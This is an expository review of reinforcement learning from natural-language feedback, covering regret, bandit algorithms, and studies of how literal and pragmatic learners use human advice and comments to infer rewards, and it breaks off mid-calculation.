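# Learning from language feedback in reinforcement learning: when words reduce regret

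## Regret, reward learning and the ways language can enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner or agent, learns what to do by acting and receiving numbers, called rewards, that grade the results. The learner does not know at the start which actions earn high rewards, so it has to try some bad ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) reported that methods at the time needed millions or billions of interactions. People rarely learn a new task this way, because somebody tells them about it. Language feedback is any natural-language signal a learner uses to improve, whether advice before it acts or a critique of what it did. Researchers want to know how much loss of reward language feedback prevents, and when it makes matters worse.

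### A forager's regret

*How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), by Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, describes an experiment with human advisers built around mushroom foraging. Each day, a novice forager reaches a patch with two mushrooms, looks at their colours and markings, eats one, and finds out how good it was, but learns nothing about the other. This is a contextual bandit, a one-step decision problem repeated many times. The learner sees a situation, picks an action and sees only that action's reward. ("One-armed bandit" is an old name for a slot machine.) Today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's patch, so the forager doesn't need to plan ahead, and her only difficulty is finding out what is good.

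The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each action or outcome according to how much it is wanted. Sumers and colleagues use a linear one,

$$R(a, w) = w^\top \phi(a),$$

where $\phi(a)$ is a list of zeros and ones recording which features mushroom $a$ has, and $w$ lists what each feature is worth. Suppose green adds 2 points, blue takes away 2 and red does nothing, while spots add 1, stripes take away 1 and a plain cap changes nothing. A spotted green mushroom is then worth 3. The forager does not know $w$. Working it out, from tastings or from what other people choose, rate or say, is reward learning.

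She faces a dilemma that every such learner faces. Eating the mushroom that looks best so far (exploitation) earns points now, while eating an unfamiliar one (exploration) may cost points and pay off later through what she learns. Regret puts both on one scale. It is the total reward a learner loses, over a run, compared with always choosing the best available action. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, defines it for a fixed set of actions as $\mu^* T - \sum_t \mu(a_t)$, where $T$ is the number of steps, $\mu(a_t)$ the average reward of the action taken at step $t$, and $\mu^*$ the average reward of the best action. In a contextual bandit the best action changes with the situation $x_t$, and the formula, which *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) gives in nearly this form, becomes

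$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\mu^*(x_t) - \mu(x_t, a_t)\big).$$

Here are five days of foraging.

| Day | On offer (true value) | She eats | Regret that day | Regret so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spotted red (1), plain green (2) | spotted red | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | plain blue (−2), plain red (0) | plain blue | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | spotted blue (−1), striped green (1) | striped green | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | plain green (2), spotted red (1) | spotted red | 1 | 4 |
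| 5 | spotted green (3), striped red (−1) | spotted green | 0 | 4 |

Perfect choices would have earned 8 points and she earned 4, so her regret is 4. On day 2 the best she could have done was zero, and the poor patch itself doesn't add to her regret, which measures only the gap between her score and the best possible score. On day 4 she failed to explore, going back to the spotted red because she knew it was decent. Hearing either "blue ones are awful" or "green is good" from a companion on the first morning would have saved her 2 points, though the two hints would have helped on different days.

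Any learner that starts out ignorant will lose some reward, so theorists study how fast the loss grows with the number of steps $T$. If it grows more slowly than $T$ (sublinear regret), the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

### Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds

The crude way to explore is to eat each kind $N$ times first, then stick with whichever had the best average. With two kinds, and rewards between 0 and 1, exploring adds at most about $N$ to the regret. The averages are then off by something like $\sqrt{\log T / N}$, so the regret from the remaining steps can be as large as $T\sqrt{\log T/N}$. A larger $N$ raises the first term and lowers the second. They balance at $N = T^{2/3}(\log T)^{1/3}$, and total regret grows at that same rate. That is sublinear, but the textbook calls this method's performance while it explores "terrible". Better methods use the results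 so far to choose what to try next.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933 and a problem about clinical trials, does this with probabilities over possible reward functions:

1. Start with a probability for each possible reward function. This is the prior.
2. Draw one reward function at random, according to those probabilities.
3. Pick the action that would be best if the drawn function were true.
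4. See the reward, and use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the functions under which that reward was likely and lower the rest. The result is the posterior, and it serves as the prior for the next round.

Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, show why the random draw helps. In their example, a learner has tried two actions a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third action five times, with two successes. A greedy learner, which always takes the action with the best estimate, will keep choosing the first more or less indefinitely. Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is the best, so it picks the first about 82% of the time, the third about 18%, and the second almost never. It therefore explores the action whose value is still uncertain. In their simulations, the greedy learner sometimes got stuck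 permanently on a worse action, while Thompson sampling had nearly always settled on the best one within a thousand steps.

The upper confidence bound method (UCB) gives every action a score and picks the highest, with no random draw. The score is the action's average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for actions tried less often. In the version that *Stochastic Contextual Bandits with Known Reward Functions* (2016) describes, the bonus is $\sqrt{2\ln n/m}$ after $n$ rounds, where $m$ is the number of times that action was chosen. Suppose that after 100 rounds one kind of mushroom has averaged 0.7 over 50 tastings and another 0.4 over 4 tastings. The first kind gets a bonus of 0.43 and a score of 1.13, and the second gets a bonus of 1.52 and a score of 1.92, so the forager eats the second. If its rewards stay low, its bonus shrinks as she eats more of it, and she stops choosing it.

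Running a separate copy of UCB for every situation means that nothing learned in one patch carries over to another. The nine kinds of mushroom in the example make 36 pairs, and each would have to be learned from scratch even though they all share just six feature values. Methods that learn the feature values directly, such as the one in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (2012), avoid this repetition. The shared features are also why a remark about one of them can be so useful, since "blue ones are awful" applies to every patch with a blue mushroom.

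### Policy gradients and GRPO

Language models learn differently, because a model can write too many different answers for anyone to keep an average reward for each. The model itself is the policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability. Policy-gradient training scores the model's attempts and adjusts its weights to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, compares several attempts at the same problem by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's own (and usually dividing by the spread of the group's rewards). Suppose two of eight attempts pass, for a reward of 1, and six fail, for 0. The average is 0.25, so before any division each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the average, and the rewards give no direction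 in which to change the weights. This is true even if a reader could name a different cause for each of eight failures, because a scalar reward is a single number for the whole attempt and doesn't record why it failed.

### Where the words go in

The earliest point at which language can enter is before the first bite, when advice such as "Green ones are usually good" can shape the learner's starting belief about rewards. Thompson sampling can include this advice in its prior. Correct advice lets the forager skip some unpleasant tastings, but wrong advice gives her a bias that later tastings have to undo. An utterance such as this one, which states how much a feature is worth, is a description.

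Words can also constrain actions. The rule "Never eat a blue one" removes options, and the forager can follow it without knowing the reason. An instruction, which names an action to take, narrows her choice even further. These constraints reduce regret immediately, but a learner who strictly obeys a mistaken rule never gathers the evidence against it. A learner with a mistaken prior does gather that evidence, as long as the prior leaves some room for doubt and she keeps tasting.

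A third way to use people's words is to build a reward model, a program that predicts how much reward an outcome deserves. Luketina and colleagues describe a common design in which one part learns which states of the world would fulfil an instruction and gives rewards on that basis, while another learns to act to earn those rewards. More recently, language models have begun to write the reward function themselves, as program code. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Eureka, in which a language model drafts reward code and revises it after reading summaries of how training went.

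In all of these cases the learner may still see rewards, but it doesn't have to. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) study a learner that acts and gets back only text. Every action has a reward, but it stays hidden from the learner, and the researchers use it only to compute regret. The forager would be in this position if she lost her sense of taste and relied on a companion who remarked, "edible, but the stripes should have put you off". Such a remark can carry more information than a number would. However, Xu and colleagues point out that no method can learn to reduce regret unless the feedback has some link to the reward.

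The last route is training a language model. *More Than a Score* (2026) separates two bodies of work. In one, a trained model uses a critique to revise its answer, or keeps notes for its next attempt, without changing its weights. In the other, the feedback changes the weights. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) takes the second approach. A model answers, a judge comments, the same model answers again with the comment in its context, and both answers go into one GRPO group. The aim is for the model to do well later without a comment. Self-distillation has the same aim, and trains a model without feedback in its context to imitate the same model with feedback.

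The same statement can enter learning by more than one of these routes. "Blue ones are awful" could lower the learner's prior estimate of the reward from blue mushrooms, remove them from the available actions or become training data. How much it reduces regret will depend on the route.

### What the studies measure

Regret is the usual measure in proofs and bandit experiments, but much of the evidence uses other measures. Work on reward learning often reports reward accuracy, which is how closely the inferred reward function matches the true one. When expert time is scarce, researchers count expert samples, the number of expert judgements that training uses. Studies that train language models mostly report test accuracy, the share of unseen problems the trained model gets right.

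Expert samples and test accuracy relate to sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves per attempt or per piece of feedback. Better sample efficiency often accompanies lower regret but does not prove it. Suppose one forager deliberately eats the most dubious mushroom in the patch each day for ten days, losing 3 points a day, and never errs after that. Another loses half a point a day for forty days before she knows as much. The first needed a quarter of the tastings but has a regret of 30, compared with 20 for the second. Sample efficiency does not count the reward lost while learning. That may be fine for a language model in training, since a wrong answer to a practice problem wastes some computing time and harms nobody, but not for a system that learns on real patients or customers.

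An agent can also have low regret when its reward estimates are inaccurate. For example, a forager who eats whatever mushrooms an expert points to has no regret, even if the forager knows almost nothing about mushrooms.

### From advice takers to verbal reinforcement learning

John McCarthy proposed a program that could take advice, the "advice taker", in 1958. Maclin and Shavlik built an early working version of the idea for reinforcement learning, described first in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (1994) and then in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (1996). A person watched the learner and occasionally made suggestions, which had to be written in a simple programming language rather than English. The system inserted these into the neural network that estimated the value of each action, and ordinary reward learning then refined them. Good advice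 raised expected reward no matter when in training it was given.

*Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues, 2004) tried to remove that obstacle and partly succeeded. Its translator turned about a third of new English sentences into entirely correct formal rules, but the learning experiments used rules that were formal from the start. The task was simulated football, in which three players kept the ball from two opponents and reward was time in possession. Whenever a rule applied ("hold the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres"), the system added or subtracted a constant 2.0 from the learned value of the action, so further learning could cancel bad advice. Two of the four rules clearly helped, one helped a little, and one, against passing along the edges, gave no consistent benefit. Combining rules typically worked less well than using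 one alone. Oddly, the helpful advice made the players better, so they lost less reward, but it did not make them learn faster. This is the reverse of the hasty forager's case. With five runs per condition, the result is only suggestive.

In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2014) used the official manual of the strategy game Civilization II, which was written for human players. Their program learned which sentences mattered, and what the words referred to, purely from the scores of simulated games. Within the first 100 steps it beat the game's built-in opponent in 53.7% of games, against 26.1% for the best version without text. A version that received the manual with its words shuffled won 40.3%, so about half of the apparent gain from reading came from something other than what the sentences meant, perhaps the larger network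 that handling text required. A program that had the manual for only the first 50 steps did as well as one that had it throughout, which makes sense for a manual aimed at beginners.

In 2019, Luketina and colleagues surveyed work on language in reinforcement learning. They divided it into language-conditional learning, where the words are part of the task (such as an instruction to carry out), and language-assisted learning, where the words may help but aren't required. Most studies were language-conditional, and most used artificial sentences built from templates. The researchers wanted more work on descriptive text that people had written for their own purposes, and expected pre-trained language models to make this feasible.

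That expectation held up well. Seven years later, the survey by Tayal and colleagues covers a field built almost entirely on such models. It sorts the work by whether language is used in defining the task, while a fixed model works on an answer, or during training, where the effect persists. But Tayal and colleagues write that the field lacks formal guarantees and that it "remains unclear when verbal feedback enhances sample efficiency or policy quality". Xu and colleagues provided some guarantees the same year for a learner that sees text but no rewards.

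## An experiment with human advisers: instructions, descriptions and regret

In the mushroom-foraging study, Sumers and colleagues first worked out in theory what a helpful adviser should say and what a learner should conclude from it. They then collected 2,772 pieces of advice from 99 people, gave each piece to simulated foragers, and measured the resulting regret.

The rewards follow the same linear rule and values as the earlier example (green 2, red 0, blue −2, spotted 1, plain 0, striped −1), so the nine kinds of mushroom are worth between −3 and 3. Every patch in the study holds three different kinds, which makes 84 possible patches. A forager who always picked the best mushroom would average 1.75 per patch, and one who picked at random would average 0.

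### Taking words at face value

The theory starts from Rational Speech Acts, a mathematical account of conversation from cognitive science. The account begins with a literal listener, who knows only what words conventionally mean. A speaker imagines this listener and chooses each utterance $u$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\, U(u))$, where $U(u)$ measures how well the utterance serves the speaker's purpose. A larger $\beta$ makes the speaker more likely to pick the best utterance. A pragmatic listener then infers from the utterance what the speaker must have known. This listener takes "I ate some of the cookies" to mean "but not all", since a speaker who had eaten them all could have said so.

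The literal forager has one rule for instructions and another for descriptions. If someone tells her to take the spotted red mushroom, she takes it whenever it is in the patch, and otherwise picks at random. She draws no conclusion about what red or spots are worth. If someone tells her that green is worth 2, she rules out every reward function that disagrees and keeps her old beliefs about the rest:

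$$L_0(w \mid u) \propto \mathbb{1}[u \text{ is true of } w]\; P(w).$$

Under her prior, each feature is equally likely to be worth any whole number from −2 to 2, so features nobody mentioned count as 0 on average. She then chooses a mushroom with probability proportional to $\exp(3 \times \text{its expected reward})$. If she expects one mushroom to be worth 2 points more than another, she is about 400 times as likely to choose it.

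### How far ahead the adviser looks

In most models of this kind, the speaker wants the listener to have accurate beliefs. Here the speaker wants the listener to earn as much reward as possible, an aim the same group had proposed in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*. The best thing to say then depends on the horizon $H$, the number of decisions the listener will make after hearing it. The speaker can see the first patch but not the later ones, and so weighs up two quantities. Present reward is what the listener should earn in the visible patch, and future reward is what she should earn on average over all 84 patches:

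$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u) + \Big(1-\frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{future}}(u).$$

An invented example shows how the balance shifts. The visible patch holds a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a plain red one worth 0 and a spotted blue one worth −1. For simplicity, suppose the forager always takes the mushroom that looks best and breaks ties at random.

- "Take the spotted red" earns 1 now. A third of all patches contain a spotted red, and she earns 1 in those. In the others she picks at random from kinds that average −1/8. Her future reward is 1/3 − 1/12 = 0.25.
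- "Blue is worth −2" leaves her choosing between the two reds, for an average of 0.5 now. Later it steers her to green and red mushrooms, which average 1, except in the single patch where all three are blue. Her future reward is 0.96.
- "Green is worth 2" doesn't help at all in this patch, where a random pick averages 0. But 64 of the 84 patches contain a green mushroom, and green ones average 2. In the other 20 she averages −1, so her future reward is 1.29.

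Weighting these by the formula gives the utility of each remark:

| Horizon | "Take the spotted red" | "Blue is worth −2" | "Green is worth 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1.00** | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.63 | **0.73** | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.81 | **0.86** |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.85 | **0.96** |

A description with present and future rewards $P_D$ and $F_D$ overtakes an instruction with $P_I$ and $F_I$ when the horizon exceeds

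$$H^* = 1 + \frac{P_I - P_D}{F_D - F_I}.$$

For the remark about blue, this is 1 + 0.5/0.71, or 1.7. The instruction is therefore best if the forager will visit one patch, and a description is best if she will visit two or more. Other instructions are better in the long run, but not by enough to change this result. An instruction's future reward here is always a quarter of the named mushroom's value, so even for "take the spotted green" it is only 0.75.

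In one of Sumers and colleagues' examples, the simulated speaker follows the same path as the horizon grows. It first mentions a spotted red mushroom, then says that blue is bad, and finally says that green is good. Averaged over all patches, instructions reach the maximum of 1.75 at a horizon of 1, and descriptions do better at longer horizons. In a shorter paper from the same year, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, simulated speakers who could use both instructions and descriptions gave only descriptions once the horizon passed 2.

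The crossing point depends on the number of mushrooms in the patch. With only three, one feature often identifies the best mushroom, so a description can do nearly as well as an instruction even at a horizon of 1. With more mushrooms, one feature identifies the best one less often, but an instruction always can, so the advantage of instructions at short horizons grows with the number of choices.

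### Working backwards from the advice

The literal forager wastes a lot of information. Somebody who knew all the rewards chose that sentence over the alternatives, and the choice is evidence about the rewards. The pragmatic forager uses it by applying Bayes' rule to the speaker model. If she knows the horizon, her posterior is

$$L_1(w \mid s, u, H) = \frac{S_1(u \mid w, s, H)\,P(w)}{\sum_{w'} S_1(u \mid w', s, H)\,P(w')},$$

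where $s$ is the visible patch and $S_1(u \mid w, s, H)$ is the probability that a speaker who knew the rewards to be $w$ would say $u$. This adapts an earlier method, inverse reward design, in which a robot treats the reward function that an engineer wrote as evidence about what the engineer wanted, and doesn't take it as the last word.

The forager usually won't know the horizon. She can assume one, or she can treat it as a second unknown and average over it:

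$$L_1(w \mid s, u) \propto P(w) \sum_H P(H)\,S_1(u \mid w, s, H).$$

To see the difference, suppose she hears "take the spotted red" in the patch above and has narrowed the possibilities down to two. In the first, which is the truth, green is worth 2 and red is worth 0. In the second, the two values are swapped. She thinks these equally likely, and she believes the speaker had only three options: this instruction, "green is worth 2" and "red is worth 2". With $\beta = 3$, the speaker model gives these numbers:

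| Horizon she has in mind | Chance of this instruction if green is best | Chance of this instruction if red is best | Her posterior that red is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 81% | 51% |
| 4 | 16% | 30% | 65% |
| 1 or 4, equally likely | 47% | 56% | 54% |

If the speaker cares only about this patch, the listener correctly learns almost nothing about green from the instruction, because the spotted red is the best of these three under both possibilities. If she assumes a horizon of 4, she expects a speaker who knew that green was best to have mentioned it. She therefore takes the omission as a sign that red is best and becomes 65% confident in that false conclusion. When she is unsure of the horizon, the form of the advice helps her, because speakers with a short horizon are much more likely to give instructions. Hearing one raises her probability for a horizon of 1 from 50% to 78%, and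 she ends up close to the cautious answer.

### The guides and their tourists

Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people on Prolific, a website for online studies, and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each played a mushroom guide and advised 28 tourists. The guide saw the patch where a tourist would start and an itinerary with zero, one or three further patches whose contents were unknown, corresponding to horizons of 1, 2 and 4. Guides knew the value of every feature and could look them up at any time.

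Guides chose their advice from drop-down menus containing nine instructions and 16 descriptions. Each description paired a feature with a value. To keep the description menu short, the researchers left out red, plain and the value 0. Guides never found out how their tourists fared, so they had to rely on their own sense of what would help.

The guides behaved roughly as the theory predicts. They favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for the rest. Most of the change came between one patch and two, and the shift between two and four only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). In total they gave 1,203 instructions and 1,569 descriptions. Nearly all of the 99 guides used both kinds, although the count is 96 in the main text and 93 in the appendix. The appendix also lists three guides who only instructed and three who only described, which brings its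 total to 99, so 93 is probably correct.

The guides departed from the theory in one respect, because they nearly always told the truth where the model predicts exaggeration. The model speaker chooses messages only for the listener's reward, whether or not they are true. Suppose spots are worth 1 and a patch has one spotted mushroom. A literal forager who hears the true value takes the mushroom about 91% of the time, because her choices are a little noisy. If she hears that spots are worth 2, she takes it more than 99% of the time. Exaggerating therefore gives her slightly more reward on average when spots have positive value.

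### Regret after 25 patches

The researchers next gave the advice to foragers who could also taste. These foragers used a modified form of Thompson sampling, which combines two sources of belief, tasting and advice, by reweighting samples:

1. Draw at least 100 candidate reward functions from the beliefs that tasting alone supports. Round the feature values to whole numbers and reject any candidate with a value outside −2 to 2.
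2. Weight each candidate by its probability given the advice, which comes from the pragmatic posterior.
3. Draw one candidate in proportion to the weights, and eat the mushroom that would be best if it were true.
4. See the reward, which includes some random noise, and update the beliefs from tasting.

A candidate is thus likely only if both sources support it. The pragmatic posterior never gives any reward function zero probability, so enough tastings can overturn a wrong inference. The literal forager handles descriptions in almost the same way, but she gives candidates that contradict the description a weight very close to zero. She obeys instructions by eating the named mushroom whenever it is in the patch, and uses Thompson sampling only when it isn't.

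For each piece of advice, Sumers and colleagues ran five foragers through 25 patches each, making 13,860 foragers for each type of listener. The table below gives their results and the percentage savings calculated from them. The future reward column shows the average reward per patch a listener would earn from the advice alone, before tasting anything.

| Listener | Future reward from advice alone | Regret after 25 patches | Saving |
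|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 | – |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 | 15.7% |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 | 19.6% |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 | 20.3% |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 | 21.3% |
| Pragmatic, knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 | 22.4% |

A single sentence from a stranger cut regret by between a sixth and a little over a fifth. The forager who took the words literally saved 1.91 points, about three quarters of the 2.59 points saved by the forager who inferred the horizon. Inferring the horizon saved only about 0.13 points more over 25 patches than assuming a horizon of 4.

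A forager who picked at random for 25 patches would have a regret of about 44, so the forager without advice was already learning most of what she needed from tasting. Regret also varied a lot between single runs, with a standard deviation of nearly 5 points even after accounting for differences in the quality of advice. The reduction in regret from advice is clear in averages over thousands of runs, but a single forager might easily not notice it.

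The last two rows of the table rank differently on the two measures. Inferring the horizon gave slightly better future reward than knowing it, apparently because guides didn't follow the theory exactly even when the experimenters fixed the horizon. But knowing the horizon gave lower regret. Sumers and colleagues attribute this to the extra uncertainty from inferring it, which fits how the measures work. For future reward, the listener acts on her average belief, so the spread of her beliefs around that average matters little. For regret, she uses Thompson sampling, which draws a single reward function, so a wider spread leads her to draw functions far from the truth and choose bad mushrooms more often.

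The comparison also slightly favours the pragmatic listeners, because the researchers set $\beta$ to 3 after finding that it worked best on these same 2,772 utterances. This bias can't explain much of the result, since the listener who inferred the horizon scored at least 0.85 for every whole-number value of $\beta$ they tried from 1 to 10, against 0.79 for the literal listener.

### Obedience and exaggeration

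The average combines opposite effects for the two kinds of advice. Compared with literal reading, pragmatic reading (with the horizon inferred) raised future reward by about 0.42 per patch on instructions but lowered it by about 0.07 on descriptions. Both differences were statistically significant.

The loss comes from expecting the guides to exaggerate, which they didn't do. A pragmatic forager who hears that spots are worth 1 thinks the true value might well be 2, because she assumes the speaker has no preference for true statements. The literal forager believes the guide and is right to. Based on the figures for each type, a listener who took descriptions literally and reasoned only about instructions would have averaged about 0.97, better than any listener in the table. Sumers and colleagues suggest a more principled fix, which is to model the speaker as preferring truth as well as reward.

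The literal forager has the opposite problem with instructions. Obeying them helps her for the first few patches, because her guide knows the rewards. But 57% of the instructions named a mushroom other than the best kind overall. These instructions were reasonable, since guides almost always named a mushroom with a positive value, and a plain green is an excellent choice where there is no spotted green. The literal forager, however, keeps eating plain greens even after she has learned from her own tastings that spotted ones are better.

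A forager who obeys "take the spotted red" for ever keeps losing points, even if she otherwise chooses perfectly. In a third of all patches she finds a spotted red and has to eat it, which loses her 0.71 points on average compared with the best mushroom there. That comes to 0.24 points per patch, or 6 over 25 patches and 24 over 100. Her regret grows in proportion to time, which good bandit methods are designed to avoid. The pragmatic forager treats the same instruction as evidence about spots and reds, and lets later tastings outweigh it.

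It is unclear how far the saving of about a fifth would carry over to other settings, because the experiment leaves a lot out. Each tourist got one utterance and could not reply or ask a question. The forager was given the exact meaning of every phrase, which is easy with menus but much harder with ordinary speech. All the guides knew the feature values perfectly and worked with the same set, with only the labels shuffled between participants. The task also had only one step, and advice about long sequences of actions would need a listener that can plan.

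Low noise probably has the opposite effect. Rewards in the simulation were easy to learn by tasting, and Sumers and colleagues point out that noisier rewards would make individual learning harder and advice relatively more valuable.

### Is the person teaching?

A pragmatic listener's conclusions depend on how accurate its model of the speaker is. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared what happens when a robot gets this model wrong (misspecification) in two ways: treating someone as a teacher when they are just going about their business, and failing to notice that someone is teaching.

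In their example, a robot has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. It sees a person use the pavement when they could have crossed the grass. A robot that assumes the person is just walking somewhere expects them to use the pavement half the time even if grass is allowed. Starting from even odds, it concludes that grass is off limits with probability 2/3. A robot that assumes the person is teaching expects them to walk on the grass if it is allowed, to show that it is fine. It therefore becomes certain that grass is off limits, which is unjustified if the person wasn't teaching.

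Milli and Dragan prove that the second robot is making the riskier bet, whatever the task. Write $H_0$ for a person who simply pursues the goal and $R_0$ for the robot that responds best to that person. Write $H_1$ for a person who teaches $R_0$, and $R_1$ for the robot that responds best to the teacher. If $U$ is the payoff they share, then

$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1).$$

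The first step holds because $R_0$ is the best response to someone who isn't teaching. The second holds because teaching $R_0$ works at least as well as not teaching it, and the third because $R_1$ is the best response to a teacher. Wrongly assuming that someone is teaching (the first term) is therefore never better than failing to recognize that they are (the third). The proof assumes that people's efforts to teach don't make the outcome worse, and that each robot responds perfectly to the person it expects.

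They then tested the robots on real behaviour, using data that Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) collected for *Showing versus Doing*. Sixty people moved around a grid of coloured tiles on the way to a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or took away 2 points, so a robot had eight possible reward functions to choose between. Some participants just tried to score points. Others knew that a learner would watch them, and that the learner's points would count towards their bonus.

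As the theory predicts, the robot that assumed teaching did worst with people who weren't teaching. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were supposed to teach, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. Part of the reason is that the teaching model fitted only 70% of these people better than the literal model did. This can't fully explain the result, because in simulations with this mixture of people, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, which would still have been enough to beat the literal robot.

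Milli and Dragan also gave the robot a mixture model that predicted people's moves much more accurately, but its inferences about the rewards did not improve either. They construct a case in which the model that better predicts people's signals is worse at inferring their goals. People with goal B sometimes give a clear signal and sometimes an ambiguous one that people with goal A also give. One model has the frequencies of these signals exactly right. The other overstates how often people with goal B give the ambiguous signal, yet it is better at inferring the goals of those who gave it. This is because people with goal B make up two thirds of the data while the prior puts their share at half, and the model's overstatement happens to offset the error in the prior.

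Sumers and colleagues respond to this warning by having the listener infer the horizon. The forager doesn't have to decide beforehand whether a guide is teaching her for the future or just pointing at a mushroom, because the form of the advice helps her tell. In the simulations of the shorter 2022 paper, listeners who assumed too long a horizon did worse than the literal listener, and inferring the horizon avoided this. With human guides, even listeners who assumed a fixed horizon beat the literal listener on both future reward and regret.

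"Literal" means different things in the two studies, so this result contradicts Milli and Dragan less directly than it might seem. Their literal robot infers rewards from what a person does. The literal forager infers nothing about rewards from an instruction, so almost any reasoning is an improvement. The pragmatic forager who assumes a horizon of 1 is a closer match to their literal robot, and she did earn less future reward than the one who assumes a horizon of 4 (0.83 against 0.91). But two thirds of the tourists were going on to other patches, so the cautious assumption was usually wrong here.

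The response is also only partial, because the forager is unsure only about the guide's horizon. She still assumes that guides care about reward and not truth, which is why she lost ground on descriptions. Some errors of this sort may be tolerable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes later theory by Skalse and Abate, which found that reward inference has no robustness to error if it assumes people act perfectly, but withstands quite a range of errors if it assumes noisy choice of the kind in the speaker model here. Those results mainly concern learning from people's actions, and it isn't obvious how well they transfer to what people say.

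Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend pragmatic robots on different grounds, arguing that such robots give people more control because they respond more readily to human cues. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack. One possible shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person puts a block at the side, which fits both shapes. If the robot initially gives the first shape a 20% probability, literal inference can raise that only to 33%, so a literal robot builds the second shape whatever the person does. A pragmatic robot takes into account that someone who wanted the second shape could have shown this by placing the block on top, so it builds the first.

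This is an advantage when the person chooses moves to send a signal, which is the case their proof covers. Suppose instead that the person isn't signalling and that the 20% belief is accurate. Someone who wants the second shape will then put the block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will misread it. The pragmatic robot builds the right shape 60% of the time and the literal robot 80%, which is the ordering that Milli and Dragan's proof requires.

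Language models face the same problem when speakers differ in how much a listener can infer from their words. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, had three 2025 models build block structures from the instructions of two speakers, who both sometimes left out a colour or a number. The model could always infer the missing detail from context with the first speaker, but with the second the obvious guess was wrong in eight of twelve such cases. A correct structure gained 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. The best policy is therefore never to question the first speaker and always to question the second when a detail is missing, since guessing in those cases loses 3.3 points on average and asking gains a net 5.

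No model came close to this. GPT-5.1 asked both speakers almost no questions, even though its confidence dropped clearly with the unreliable one in a separate test. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked each speaker about 12 questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 asked the reliable speaker 8.5 and the unreliable one 9.5. In the confidence test, where questions got no answers, people who typed questions did so on 37% of trials with the unreliable speaker and 28% with the reliable one.

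## Studies that turn people's comments into a reward function

The mushroom guides picked their advice from menus, and the forager already knew exactly what every item meant. People who type their own comments write things like "top left would have been better" or "anything but american". A learner has to convert such sentences into numbers before it can update its beliefs about rewards, and it may do this incorrectly even when the comment is sound.

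The experiments below measured different things. In a collecting game and a path-finding task, researchers scored learners by how much of the available reward the learners missed, which is close to regret. A flight-booking study measured only how accurately the learner inferred people's preferences, and the main study with a robot arm measured user ratings and time.

### Sentiment, features and regression

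In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had 104 pairs of people play a collecting game. One player, the learner, had eight seconds per round to steer a robot around a field of 20 coloured shapes. Each object was worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on its colour and shape, but only the other player, the teacher, could see the values. After each of ten rounds, the teacher sent the learner chat messages, which could say anything. Teachers praised or criticized the robot's choices in 63% of rounds, described what objects were worth in 34%, and named something the robot should have done in only 6%. They tended to start with descriptions and move to praise as the learner improved.

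Sumers and colleagues then built programs to take the learner's place. The simplest, which they call literal, converts a message like this:

1. Split the message at punctuation marks and treat each piece as a separate comment.
2. Score the sentiment of each piece with VADER, a program made for social media posts, which returns a number between −1 and 1. Multiply it by 30.
3. Sort the comment into one of three types: a verdict on what the robot did, a suggestion of something else, or a description.
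4. List the features the comment concerns. For a verdict, these are the features of everything the robot just collected. For a suggestion, they are those of the objects in the corner it names, and for a description, the colours and shapes it mentions. Scale the list so that it adds up to 1.
5. Treat the sentiment $\zeta$ as a noisy measurement of what those features are worth, $\zeta = f^\top w + \text{noise}$, where $f$ is the list of features and $w$ the teacher's reward weights. Update the beliefs about $w$ by Bayes' rule.

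Take the comment "The light-blue squares are high valued", which scored +13. Before hearing it, the learner estimates that a blue square is worth 0, with a variance of 25. The comment counts as a measurement with a variance of 0.5. Bayes' rule weights each number by the inverse of its variance, so the new estimate is

$$\frac{0/25 + 13/0.5}{1/25 + 1/0.5} = \frac{26}{2.04} \approx 12.7,$$

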